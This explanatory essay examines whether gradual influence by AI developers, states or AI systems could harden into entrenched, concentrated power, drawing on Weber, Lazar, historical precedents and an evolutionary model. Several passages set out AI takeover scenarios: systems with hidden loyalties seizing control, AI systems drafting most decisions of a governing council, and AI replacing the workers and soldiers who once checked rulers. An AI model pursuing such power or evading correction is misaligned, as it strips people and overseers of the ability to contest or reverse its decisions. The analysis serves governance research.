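# How influence accumulates gradually in AI systems and their developers, and whether it leads to concentrated power

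## What separates influence from concentrated power?

Power can accumulate gradually. A person or organisation takes on a task, does it well enough to keep it, and gains a little more say each year, until it holds power that others can't easily take back, without ever having seized it. Historians know this pattern from rulers who took charge for a single emergency and then stayed. AI governance researchers now ask whether something similar could happen with the companies that build advanced AI, the governments that direct those companies, or the AI systems themselves, as people hand more decisions over to them.

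The companies discussed here are mostly *frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their systems are increasingly *AI agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks by using software and other tools. Where a chatbot would suggest an itinerary, an agent can also compare the flights, fill in the booking form and pay. Frontier developers and their systems already affect what a great many people do. Whether that amounts to concentrated power, or is leading to it, depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

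### Influence, power and authority

*Influence* is the ability to affect what others decide, whether or not they could refuse. A restaurant critic, for example, has influence over where people eat. *Power* is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. This idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, a person can hold it for years without using it. It can rest on money, soldiers or control of the only well in the village.

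Weber thought this concept too broad for most purposes, so he defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft*, which his translator renders as "imperative control", meaning the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. If a big bank can force other banks into a cartel, Weber does not call this authority. It would become authority if the bank's managers could give the other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders said. The bank has power as defined above in either case, because the other banks resist and lose. Weber admitted that the transitions are gradual, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery, and he took this as a reason for sharper definitions. He also noted that people may obey because they believe a command is legitimate or because they see no acceptable alternative.

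In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to" do something from "power over" other people. Someone with no artistic training who can now produce a decent illustration with AI has gained the first kind, while an employer whose software reads the staff's messages has gained the second. Power over others varies in degree (how much the holder can do to a person), scope (how much of that person's life it covers) and concentration (how many people are subject to the same holder).

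Lazar also points out that a system can have little power over individuals but considerable power over a collective outcome. If an electorate is evenly split, a system that can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter but quite a lot over who wins. An AI assistant with very many users could be in that position without any user noticing anything worth complaining about.

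### How a temporary role hardens

In a hypothetical gardening club, the treasurer falls ill in March, and another member, Ines, agrees to keep the books until the annual meeting in October. This is *temporary leadership*, a leading role that someone is given or takes on for a limited time or task. At first Ines has only influence. When the members ask her whether the club can afford a new shed, she says probably not, and they drop the idea, though they could have gone ahead.

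In October the club is halfway through replacing its water pipes. Ines knows the contractor, so the members ask her to stay until he finishes. He finishes in the spring, but the secretary copies the next agenda from the last one, which had no election on it, and Ines carries on. By the third year she is deciding who gets each vacant plot. She has power in Weber's sense, because one of her choices stands even though several members object to it.

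By the fifth year the water contract is in Ines's name and only she has the bank passwords. A few members would like a new treasurer, but the change would require a new contract and possibly mean a July without water, so they decide to put up with her. Ines has reached *dominance*, a leading position that those subject to it can no longer end without more disruption than they will accept. She got there through *entrenchment*, the process by which a position becomes very hard or impossible to reverse.

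The story shows the three mechanisms that recur in accounts of how temporary leaders become permanent. The half-laid pipes were an *accepted justification*, a reason for a leader's position that those affected treat as valid. The copied agenda was an example of *institutional inertia*, the tendency of rules, offices and routines to outlast the reason for them. The members' worry about a dry July was an example of *fear of withdrawal*, which covers both followers' fear of losing what a leader provides and the leader's fear of what follows from stepping down. Ines might have had the second fear if she had been careless with the receipts.

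The more dependent the members are, the stronger their fear. *Dependence* is how much one party needs what another provides, given the alternatives. If the club next door had empty plots and running water, the members could remove Ines much more easily.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment broadly as anything that makes political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. Entrenchment is formal when it works through the rules for making changes, such as a two-thirds requirement for repeal, and functional when it works by any other means. Social Security, the American state pension, is functionally entrenched because no legal barrier protects it from repeal, but the programme created a large group of people who would fight to keep it. Functional entrenchment can also work by weakening opponents. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature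 passed a labour law that sharply restricted public-sector unions but exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor.

Levinson and Sachs concede that widening entrenchment to include functional entrenchment makes it hard to say where entrenchment stops and ordinary politics begins. Entrenchment isn't always sinister, since constitutions exist partly to entrench rights. The sociologist Paul Starr, in a book on entrenchment that Wolfe reviews in *The Eternal Power Elite*, describes the prize in such struggles as "irreversibility, or as close to it as the institutions of a society can come". Entrenchment can also fail, as it did for American slave owners, who had come very close to irreversibility.

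*Concentrated power* is a condition in which one actor or a small group makes the decisions that matter and others cannot effectively contest them. Ines does not have this kind of power, because she controls only vegetables and anyone who is dissatisfied can leave. Dominance in a single relationship, even when it is secure, falls well short of concentrated power. It can become concentrated power only if its scope widens and people can no longer leave.

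### A test for extreme concentration

In 2026 Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, proposed a definition that makes this gap explicit. It takes its idea of power from Weber and has three components, all of which a scenario must meet:

- AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).
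- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Most of the evidence people cite about AI and power concerns the first component. Stead and Hobbs, for example, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures show who is well placed to acquire power, but not whether anybody has lost the ability to say no. The same is true of a *lead*, meaning a measurable advantage over the nearest rival in capability, revenue or computing resources.

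The second component is stricter than Weber's definition, under which an actor has power if it could overcome resistance. Stead and Hobbs also require the actor to use that power, for example through mass surveillance or by using its control of indispensable AI infrastructure to dictate terms to governments. This requirement is hard to apply when everyone adjusts in advance to what the powerful actor is likely to want, so that it never has to insist. The sensible reading is that such a case counts if the adjusting leaves most people without a real say, but it will be hard to document.

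The third component is the main difference between a big company and a permanent ruler. Stead and Hobbs list several ways to meet it. AI could let a head of state or a chief executive manage without the generals, officials or senior staff who might otherwise remove them. Workers and soldiers could lose their leverage once nobody needs their labour. A society could come to depend on AI systems for its basic functioning, or the alternatives could disappear.

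How long the result must last is less clear. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) use "locked in" only for conditions that persist for an extremely long time, such as a totalitarian regime that nothing can remove, and they are concerned with a future that starts roughly a century from now. Stead and Hobbs give no number of years. Even so, a developer that leads for five years and then loses its customers to a rival clearly fails the test, however overbearing it was while it led.

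Other definitions would give different answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, defines the corresponding risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful systems, and increasing inequality as a result. This definition doesn't require that a majority be disempowered or that the change be irreversible. One participant argued that centralisation is already here, citing the share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that its ten biggest members now make up. That is a fair point under the Delphi definition, but under Stead and Hobbs's it is again evidence about the first component.

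*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a more demanding definition, under which a small number of people must make all of the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in a powerful country would not meet this definition, because no government today makes all of those decisions. Companies are even further from meeting it. By the article's figures, Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has sales equal to around 0.6% of world output, and this overstates its weight because it compares sales with value added.

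Stead and Hobbs's three-part test falls between these two definitions and suits the question of accumulation better than either, because its components can be checked one at a time. The Delphi definition would decide the answer without any examination of whether influence becomes entrenched. The 80,000 Hours definition describes the end point and gives little help in judging how close a given actor is to it.

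These definitions are hard to apply because "severely" and "meaningfully" have no threshold, and nobody can be certain that an order is irreversible until they have tried to reverse it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the European Union, offers more concrete signs. It treats concentrated power as most troubling when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. Researchers can investigate each of these today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that concentration does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

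### Gradual accumulation and sudden seizure

Stead and Hobbs allow that power could concentrate at different speeds. One country or laboratory might build a lead gradually, through small gains that reinforce each other. It might pull ahead rapidly if AI systems began to improve AI systems in a fast feedback loop. Or control might change hands instantly, through hacking, force, or AI systems built with a hidden loyalty. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a similar distinction for catastrophes in general, contrasting the "decisive" picture, an abrupt event on a huge scale, with an accumulation of smaller harms that eventually crosses a critical threshold.

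The speed of a shift in power doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A president who dismantles the courts over ten years acts slowly but deliberately. A whole population could lose its leverage within a few years because employers and ministries each automated for their own reasons, without anyone intending that result. The gardening club is a slow and mostly unplanned case.

In practice, gradual and sudden shifts in power mix. 80,000 Hours calls the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader "blurry and political", and says a seizure of power could come early, as one step among many, or late, after power had already become concentrated. There may also be no visible break at all. An 80,000 Hours podcast with Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article and is a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which elections continue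 and voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Gradual change leaves time to correct course, but it makes the need for correction less obvious than a coup would.

### Who would hold the power

An AI system, the company that develops it, or the state that commands either could hold power. Often the AI system is only a tool. Lazar's rule of thumb is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. Software that applies a bank's fixed rules fails the last condition, so the power belongs to the bank. A system that learned its own behaviour, and works too fast and too widely for its operators to control, may meet all three conditions, and it need not be conscious to do so.

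*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses a weaker test than Lazar's to classify some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. An entity counts as an actor when others must adapt their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. One of the paper's examples is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account. But the bank could presumably switch the system off or retune it, in which case the bank would still hold the power under Lazar's condition. Lazar's condition is the better guide to who ends up in control, because it depends on whether anyone can still overrule the machine. The weaker test is useful for spotting where people might be losing that ability.

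Companies and states differ in what restrains them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would follow if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, grew into something like a world government. It concludes, as a weakly held view, that a government should lead such a project, partly because corporate governance was never designed for political power or tested on it. One objection, made by 80,000 Hours, is that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

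The three holders can also overlap so much that it is unclear which one has the power. In a fictional story from 80,000 Hours, the American government sets up a council to run all of the country's AI development. A leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years, the company's systems draft most of the council's proposals and its models evaluate the options. The state still has the legal authority and the company has a third of the seats, but the AI systems make most of the decisions.

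## How have temporary leaders become lasting rulers?

The council in that story is fictional, but real rulers have gained power in much the same way, while older institutions stayed formally in charge. In the fifth century BC, other Greek cities asked Athens to lead an alliance, which Athens then turned into an empire. For three centuries, Rome appointed emergency leaders called dictators without losing control of them, but it later lost its republic to men who held power much longer than those dictators had. The English East India Company started with a fifteen-year trading privilege and came to govern much of India. Armies also played a part in these cases, along with accepted justifications, institutional inertia and fear of withdrawal.

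### Athens and the Delian League

In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of Greek cities under Spartan command drove off a Persian invasion. The allies then went on the offensive, but the Spartan commander, Pausanias, behaved so badly that they no longer wanted him in charge. Sparta recalled him and sent a replacement with a small force, but the allies refused to follow the replacement too. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Sparta then withdrew because the Spartans wanted to be rid of the war, feared that service abroad would corrupt more of their officers, and considered the Athenians competent and friendly.

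In 478/477 BC Athens took command because the allies wanted it to. The new alliance, which historians call the Delian League, met and kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money, and Athenian officials collected the payments. The first assessment was 460 talents a year, and one talent would pay a warship's crew for roughly a month. The members were independent at first and made decisions in a common council.

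The accepted justification for the alliance was revenge on Persia. Richard Crawley translates Thucydides' word for this aim as "professed object" and Henry Dale translates it as "pretext", so Thucydides may have suspected that Athens had other aims from the start. The task also had no set end. The members swore an oath and dropped lumps of iron into the sea to show that the alliance was permanent, and they don't seem to have agreed on any way for a city to leave.

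Naxos tried to leave the Delian League in about 471 BC, when the league was about seven years old. Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. Thucydides calls this the first time that Athens broke the agreement by subjugating an ally.

Many of Athens's allies grew tired of sending their men on long campaigns and arranged to pay money instead of supplying ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy. Thucydides blames the allies for the result, because any that revolted lacked the resources and experience to fight the fleet they had helped pay for. By the time Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, only Chios and Lesbos still contributed ships, and Thucydides says that Athens had taken the others' ships away "by degrees". Each city had a decent reason to pay, since its citizens could stay at home, but paying made it dependent on Athens, and this became obvious only when a city wanted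 to leave.

The payments can't explain everything, because Athens was also much stronger than any single ally and no outside power was stepping in. In 465 BC the island of Thasos revolted in a dispute with Athens over markets and a mine on the mainland opposite. Thucydides reports that the Athenians beat the Thasians at sea, so Thasos evidently still had a fleet. It asked Sparta for help, but an earthquake and a revolt of Sparta's serfs kept the Spartans at home. After a siege of more than two years Thasos surrendered, and Athens took its ships and its mine and made it pull down its walls.

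In 454 BC Athens moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. The official reason was safety, which was plausible because the Persians had just destroyed a large Athenian expedition in Egypt. But the move also gave Athenian politicians easy access to the money, and some of Pericles's rivals accused him of spending it on grand buildings such as the Parthenon. Major fighting with Persia ended within a few years, but the tribute continued, probably in part because the annual payments had become routine. Cities also risked attack by the Athenian fleet if they stopped paying.

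Thucydides has Athenian envoys explain their empire in a speech at Sparta in 432 BC. He composed such speeches partly from what he thought the occasion called for, so this one is an informed reconstruction. The envoys say that Athens acquired the empire without violence, because Sparta had abandoned the war and the allies had asked Athens to lead. They say that fear first drove Athens to expand it, followed by honour and self-interest. Later, when almost everyone hated Athens and some allies had already revolted, "it appeared no longer safe to give up our empire", particularly because any city that left would go over to Sparta.

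Two years after that speech, Pericles told the Athenians much the same thing. Plague had struck the city, and a Spartan army had recently ravaged the countryside and left. In Thucydides' version, he calls the empire a tyranny and adds that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe." Here the leader is the one who fears withdrawal, and Athens had largely created the danger itself. Every revolt it crushed gave more people a reason to want revenge, which made stepping back look riskier.

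Both speeches are advocacy. The envoys were defending the empire in front of its enemies, and Pericles wanted to keep his fellow citizens in the war. Athens never tried letting the allies go, so nobody found out whether he was right, but losing the war and the empire in 404 BC was a partial test. Corinth and Thebes hated Athens enough to want the city destroyed, as Pericles had warned, but Sparta refused and Athens survived.

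At the meeting in 432 BC, the Corinthians complained that Sparta had allowed Athens to fortify itself and had then waited until its power was "becoming twice its original size". They blamed Sparta more than Athens, because Sparta could have stopped it. The argument was self-serving, since Corinth wanted Sparta to fight, but it does identify a reason gradual change is hard to stop. No single step seemed worth a war to Sparta, the only power able to resist.

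### The Roman dictatorship and Augustus

Two consuls shared the Roman Republic's highest regular office for a year, and other elected officials ran their own areas largely independently. This arrangement could be slow in an emergency, so the Romans sometimes appointed a *dictator*, which at the time meant a crisis manager. The Senate would recommend the appointment, and one of the consuls would name someone other than himself. The dictator received a defined task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election, and served until he had completed it or six months had passed, whichever came first.

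In the essay series *Collections*, the historian Devereaux (2022) counts about 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. None of the dictators seized control of the state. The most famous, Cincinnatus, resigned after 15 days in 458 BC, and he or a relative did so again after 21 days in 439 BC. Dictators normally gave up the job, though rarely so soon. Because the time limit was so short, a politician gained more by fixing the problem and leaving early than by staying for his last few weeks. In 494 BC Manius Valerius defeated the foreign enemy he had been appointed to fight, urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented common people, and resigned when it refused.

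The evidence for the earliest dictators is weak because the Romans only began to write history centuries later, and some scholars doubt that the six-month limit was a firm rule. But the later part of the list is better documented, and it contains no usurpers either.

Devereaux explains the record by noting that these dictators lacked the tools to take over. The other officials stayed in office and didn't have to cooperate. A dictator could not make laws on his own, and he had no authority over the tribunes, who protected the common people and could block official acts. To seize power, he would have needed his soldiers, who were citizens, to help abolish their own voting rights, and he didn't command them long enough to win them over. Every dictator had an accepted justification, usually a war, but the office ended by default, so he would have had to act to keep it. He could also leave it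 without much to fear.

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for well over a century. Their wars were now overseas and lasted for years, so they extended generals' commands, and this is where power began to accumulate. Leaving an experienced commander in charge of a distant campaign made sense, but it also meant that armies spent years under the same man. Sulla had held commands for three years running when his opponents in Rome took the next one away from him in 88 BC, and he marched his army on the city. By his second march, in 83 BC, his soldiers had served under him for more than five years. Devereaux notes that they also had their own reason to keep him in power, because if he lost, their service might come to look like a crime.

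In 82 BC Sulla revived the title of dictator without the old office's limits. An assembly that knew his troops were killing his opponents by the thousand passed a law making him dictator with no time limit, the right to make laws by himself, and immunity from the tribunes. Devereaux thinks Sulla wanted the old title because it would make his reforms look traditional. If so, he was relying on the legitimacy that earlier dictators had given the title by stepping down.

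Appian's *Civil Wars*, written in the second century AD, records that the Roman dictator Sulla resigned in 79 BC, offered to account for his conduct to anyone who was dissatisfied, and walked to the forum as a private citizen without anyone touching him. Appian wonders whether the onlookers were still in awe of him, ashamed to ask for an accounting, or even grateful. Another explanation is that Sulla had killed most of the people he would have needed to fear. His example still shows that a ruler with absolute power can give it up and survive.

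Some Romans saw that the long commands were more dangerous than the old dictatorship. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written in the third century AD, includes an unsuccessful speech against giving the general Pompey sweeping powers to fight pirates in 67 BC. The speaker argues that if Rome needs an extraordinary official, it should appoint a dictator, because a dictator serves for at most six months and can't act outside Italy.

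Julius Caesar commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC and turned it against the Republic in 49. Some ancient writers believed he did so partly because he expected his enemies to prosecute him once he gave up his command, which would be another case of the leader's fear. He became dictator for eleven days that year and then for longer periods, and in early 44 BC he took the title for life. According to Devereaux, many of Caesar's supporters in the Senate had probably hoped he would eventually resign, as Sulla had. The new title ended that hope, and conspirators killed him on 15 March. Soon afterwards his deputy, Mark Antony, passed a popular law that abolished the dictatorship and made accepting it punishable by death.

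Caesar's heir, Augustus, was more careful to put time limits on his power. In 27 BC, after winning the civil wars, he accepted ten years' control of the provinces where most of the army was stationed. When a crowd begged him to become dictator during a food shortage in 22 BC, he refused, tearing his clothes in protest, and took charge of the grain supply instead. According to Cassius Dio, the Romans extended his original ten years by five, then by another five, and then by ten on three further occasions, so he ruled until his death through renewals of a fixed term.

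Augustus renewed his term for familiar reasons. Dio writes that in 18 BC he added five years to it because he saw that public business needed close attention and he feared assassination. He sometimes wore a breastplate under his clothes, though Dio says he didn't expect it to help much. In AD 13 he accepted his last ten years "with seeming reluctance", and he died the next year.

Dio recognized that Augustus stayed in power because he controlled the money and the soldiers. The renewals made this easier to accept. The end date probably helps explain why Caesar, who dropped it, was killed and Augustus, who kept it, survived. But Augustus had also outlived or defeated his rivals, and after decades of civil war few Romans wanted another. Later emperors received their power for life from the beginning, but in Dio's day, two centuries after the time limit had disappeared, they still held a celebration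 every ten years as if they were renewing it.

### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Her successor, James I, removed the time limit in 1609. For most of the next century and a half, the Company traded from fortified posts on the Indian coast, which it generally held with the permission of Indian rulers.

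The Company became a government through war. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal with help from one of his commanders, whom they installed in his place. In 1764 they won a larger battle against a coalition that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The following year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The grant gave the Company a legal justification, as a tax collector for the existing sovereign, and the Company continued to present itself as acting under Mughal authority. It was still issuing coins in the Mughal emperor's name in the 1830s, long after the emperor had lost any say over Bengal.

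Gautam Mukunda writes in a Bloomberg column that the Company raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least one million people and possibly as many as ten million. The Company also ran courts. Its army eventually had about 260,000 men, around twice as many as Britain's, and they swore allegiance to the Company, not to the Crown.

The British state was much older than the East India Company and could have reined it in at any point, but it had begun to need the Company. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and according to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned its shares or received money from it. When the Company ran short of cash in 1772, the government rescued it for fear of losing it, since its failure would have reduced public revenue and left nobody in charge of Bengal.

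In return, Parliament asked for more control over the East India Company. An act of 1773 put a governor-general in charge of Bengal and gave ministers some oversight. In 1784 Parliament set up a board in London to supervise the Company's political decisions. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. Yet Parliament left the Company governing each time its charter came up for renewal. The Company still ruled a large part of the subcontinent after it had lost the right to trade, which is a clear example of institutional inertia.

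In 1857 much of the Company's army in northern India mutinied, and the mutiny grew into a wider rebellion. Britain suppressed it, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. From London, it looked as if the state had brought an overgrown company under control, 85 years after its first serious attempt. But removing a powerful ruler does not by itself give the people it ruled more say, and Indians remained under foreign rule, now by the Crown, until 1947.

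### The problem with collecting precedents

Athens, Augustus and the East India Company are famous because they won. Writers who worry about AI have compiled long lists of similar precedents, including Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and the Company. These lists omit the expeditions and factions that failed, which researchers call selecting on the outcome.

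The East India Company shows that a private company can end up ruling millions of people. Even a long list of such takeovers, though, is good evidence only that they can happen, not that they are likely or that the traits the winners shared made them win.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 temporary leaders became lasting rulers, and that all 10 had a justification their followers accepted. If 80 of the other 90 leaders also had one, then leaders with an accepted justification had a 10 in 90 chance of becoming lasting rulers, or about 11%, which is barely above the 10% for all leaders. If only 5 of the other 90 had one, the chance was 10 in 15, or about 67%. A list of the 10 lasting rulers would be the same in both cases, so readers couldn't use it to determine which case was real.

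Successful cases can still show which conditions weren't necessary, as well as what is possible. Nobody in Bengal invited the Company to lead them, for example, so a takeover doesn't have to begin with an invitation. The order of events within a case can also rule out explanations. The Athenian envoys said that giving up the empire became unsafe after some allies had already revolted, so that fear can help explain why Athens kept its empire but not how it acquired one.

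An estimate of how often temporary power becomes permanent has to include the leaders who gave it up. Of the cases here, the 85 Roman dictatorships are the best set for this. If every term had carried the same independent risk of a takeover, 85 terms without one would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below about 3.5% per term. This estimate is rough because the terms weren't independent. The same institutions protected all of them, and when those institutions weakened, the risk rose for every dictatorship at once. But the record does rule out the popular idea that an emergency office with great powers is bound to produce a tyrant sooner or later. Devereaux concludes that the safeguards around the office mattered more than the office itself, and he points out that Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome while holding ordinary commands.

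Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Levant Company, another English chartered monopoly, traded with the Ottoman Empire from the late sixteenth century until 1825 and never governed a province, presumably because the Ottoman state was too strong to displace. Sparta left the alliance that Athens turned into an empire. A fair count would also include societies whose chiefs hold authority for only one season of the year, and leaders elsewhere who stepped down. Nobody can say how many such cases there have been, because uneventful departures leave few traces and historians rarely write about them.

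### What differs when the actor is an AI company or an AI system

Mukunda directly compares frontier developers to the East India Company, their nearest match. He notes that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended a recent G7 summit alongside heads of government, and that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the spending didn't achieve its aim. Mukunda responds that every American politician now knows the risk of annoying the industry.

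He concedes that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, although he suspects that drones may make them unnecessary. The lack of an army weakens the analogy more than he allows. Athens could besiege a city that left its alliance, and the Company could depose a ruler who resisted, while a business that cancels its contract with an AI developer faces some inconvenience. The Company's directors also ruled a territory months away from London by sea, whereas the large AI developers have their offices and staff inside states with working courts and police forces. To become impossible to remove, a developer would mainly have to make others dependent on it.

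The three mechanisms apply unevenly to AI systems. People can accept a justification for leaving decisions to software, keep using it out of habit, and dread the day it stops working, even if the software wants nothing. The leader's own fear of stepping down can apply to the executives of AI companies, who have lives and property to lose, as Pericles and Caesar did. These historical cases can't establish whether an AI system could have anything that works in a similar way.

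Human rulers have also needed many people to carry out their orders, such as Athens's rowers and Augustus's legionaries. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and its rule ended after many of them stopped obeying. An actor that could run its administration and weapons with AI would not have this weakness, which is why Stead and Hobbs list the loss of workers' and soldiers' leverage among the ways power could become entrenched. No ruler in these three cases had that option, so the precedents may understate how secure such an actor would be.

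Augustus died at 75 and had to leave his position to someone else. Software doesn't grow old, but developers currently replace their models so often that few lead the field for as long as a year. Roman consuls held office for about the same time, and the Republic lasted for centuries under that system. The consuls, however, came from different families and were often rivals, while each new model usually comes from the same company as the one before.

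## Why do people accept a leader's growing power?

Athens had a fleet and Augustus had legions, but neither could have forced every subject to obey every day, so most people must have complied without a soldier present. Weber distinguished people who obey because they believe a command is legitimate from people who obey because they see no alternative. Observers have a hard time telling the two apart, because both groups behave the same way.

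### Weber's grounds of legitimacy

Weber argued that rulers don't rely on force or self-interest alone, and that they also try to make people believe in their right to rule. He sorted these beliefs by what they rest on:

- *Legal* authority rests on rules. People obey an official because she obtained her office correctly and gives orders within its limits, and they would obey her successor just as readily.
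- *Traditional* authority rests on custom. People obey a king because their parents obeyed his father.
- *Charismatic* authority rests on a person's apparent gifts. People follow a prophet or a war hero because they think he is extraordinary.

Real rulers mix these. Augustus, for example, had a fixed legal term as well as the prestige of having ended the civil wars.

Charismatic authority is the most relevant to temporary leaders, because it tends to arise in a crisis. Weber also thought it the least stable. A war leader who keeps losing battles soon loses his followers, and when he dies there is no procedure for replacing him. His authority can last only if it turns into custom or law, which Weber's translators call *routinization*. His followers may accept an heir he names, or decide that his charisma runs in his family. They may also attach the charisma to the office, as when a priest's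 blessing counts because he was ordained, whatever the congregation thinks of him.

Weber thought much of the pressure to make temporary leadership permanent came from the leader's staff. Disciples and officers who gave up ordinary lives to follow a leader eventually want salaries and security, which they can have only if the leader's position continues. The position can therefore become permanent even if the leader has no great wish to stay. People's reasons for obeying also change over time. People who first obeyed a man because he won a battle later obey him because he holds a title, which he can keep without winning any more battles.

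A justification can also work without convincing many people. In an informal discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, one contributor suggests that a thin excuse is enough when the audience is barely paying attention, because most people prefer not to stir up trouble. Another replies that rivals have good reason to expose a leader's abuses, so excuses should fail as long as someone can still challenge the leader. Neither offers evidence, but the exchange suggests that a weak excuse might succeed just by leaving each bystander unsure whether anyone else would object.

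Claus (2025) argues in *The Law of Constitutional Capture* that legal systems grow out of people's expectations of one another, and that in a democracy, a single chief executive is uniquely able to shift those expectations. If he is right, courts and legislatures offer less protection than they appear to, because their power depends on people expecting others to obey them.

### Societies that restrain their leaders

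Many societies have refused to let leaders accumulate power. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes bands of 20 to 30 mobile hunter-gatherers in which the male hunters make major decisions by consensus. They discourage anyone who tries to dominate the others, first with ridicule and in extreme cases with exile or execution.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that some people in such bands still want to be in charge, but the rest of the group acts together to keep them down. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes this arrangement as an upside-down pyramid of power. Boehm inferred that prehistoric bands did the same, though his evidence comes mainly from recent ones. The equality also has limits, since a consensus of male hunters leaves out the women.

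In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the idea that early societies were all alike. They collect cases of people who switched between political systems during the year. In the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of the Nambikwara of Brazil, chiefs gave orders in the dry season, when their bands foraged, but had to rely on persuasion in the rainy season, when people settled in villages and grew crops.

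On the North American Great Plains, peoples such as the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed police for the annual bison hunt. One impatient hunter could scare off a herd that everyone needed, so the police could whip offenders or destroy their property. The police lost these powers when the season ended, and different clans or warrior societies took turns at the job, so this year's policeman could expect to be policed by others next year. People accepted this coercion because it protected the hunt, and it did not grow into permanent rule. The case is weaker evidence about the distant past, because Plains societies had changed a great deal after they acquired horses from Europeans.

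### A model of how followers become stuck

If foragers were good at stopping would-be chiefs, it is puzzling that many of their descendants ended up under despots. A despot needs enforcers, but he can't support them until he controls some surplus. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) proposes a solution in which nobody has to use force at the start. Its computer simulation follows a population on 50 patches of land over thousands of generations.

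Each person in the simulation prefers either to have a leader or to live without one, and children usually inherit the preference. In every generation, the people on each patch who want a leader get one picked at random from among themselves, and the rest of that group become followers. Those who prefer no leader form a separate group on the same patch.

**Producing a surplus.** Each group attempts a joint project, such as an irrigation system. It succeeds with probability e^(−γn), where n is the group's size and γ measures how quickly coordination breaks down as the group grows. A leader lowers γ. In one set of runs, γ is 0.01 with a leader and 0.1 without, so a group of 20 succeeds about 82% of the time with a leader and about 14% of the time without one.

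The leader keeps a share of the surplus and uses it to have more children. The rest increases the number of people the group can support. Suppose a group of 20 produces 20 units when it succeeds, which happens 82% of the time with a leader and 14% of the time without one. If the leader keeps half, the group has about 8 units left to share on average, compared with fewer than 3 in a leaderless group. By this rough arithmetic, which ignores diminishing returns, the leader could take more than 80% before the followers would do better without a leader.

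The result depends on how much the leader helps. If γ is 0.02 without a leader, a leaderless group of 20 succeeds 67% of the time, and followers are worse off with a leader who takes more than about 18%. When Powers and Lehmann ran the simulation with this value, hierarchy did not spread.

A surplus supports more people, who then produce a larger surplus. In one run of Powers and Lehmann's model, leaderless groups levelled off at around 40 people, while groups with leaders reached about 80. The bigger groups crowded out the leaderless people on the same land, so people could no longer go back to living without a leader. When Powers and Lehmann limited how much a surplus could increase the population, leaders still appeared, but hierarchy was unstable.

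If the leader takes more than followers will tolerate, the followers' children can move to another patch, but some die on the way. When moving is safe, leaders have to share or lose their followers. As moving becomes more dangerous, tolerant followers have more descendants than restless ones, so over generations tolerance spreads and leaders take more.

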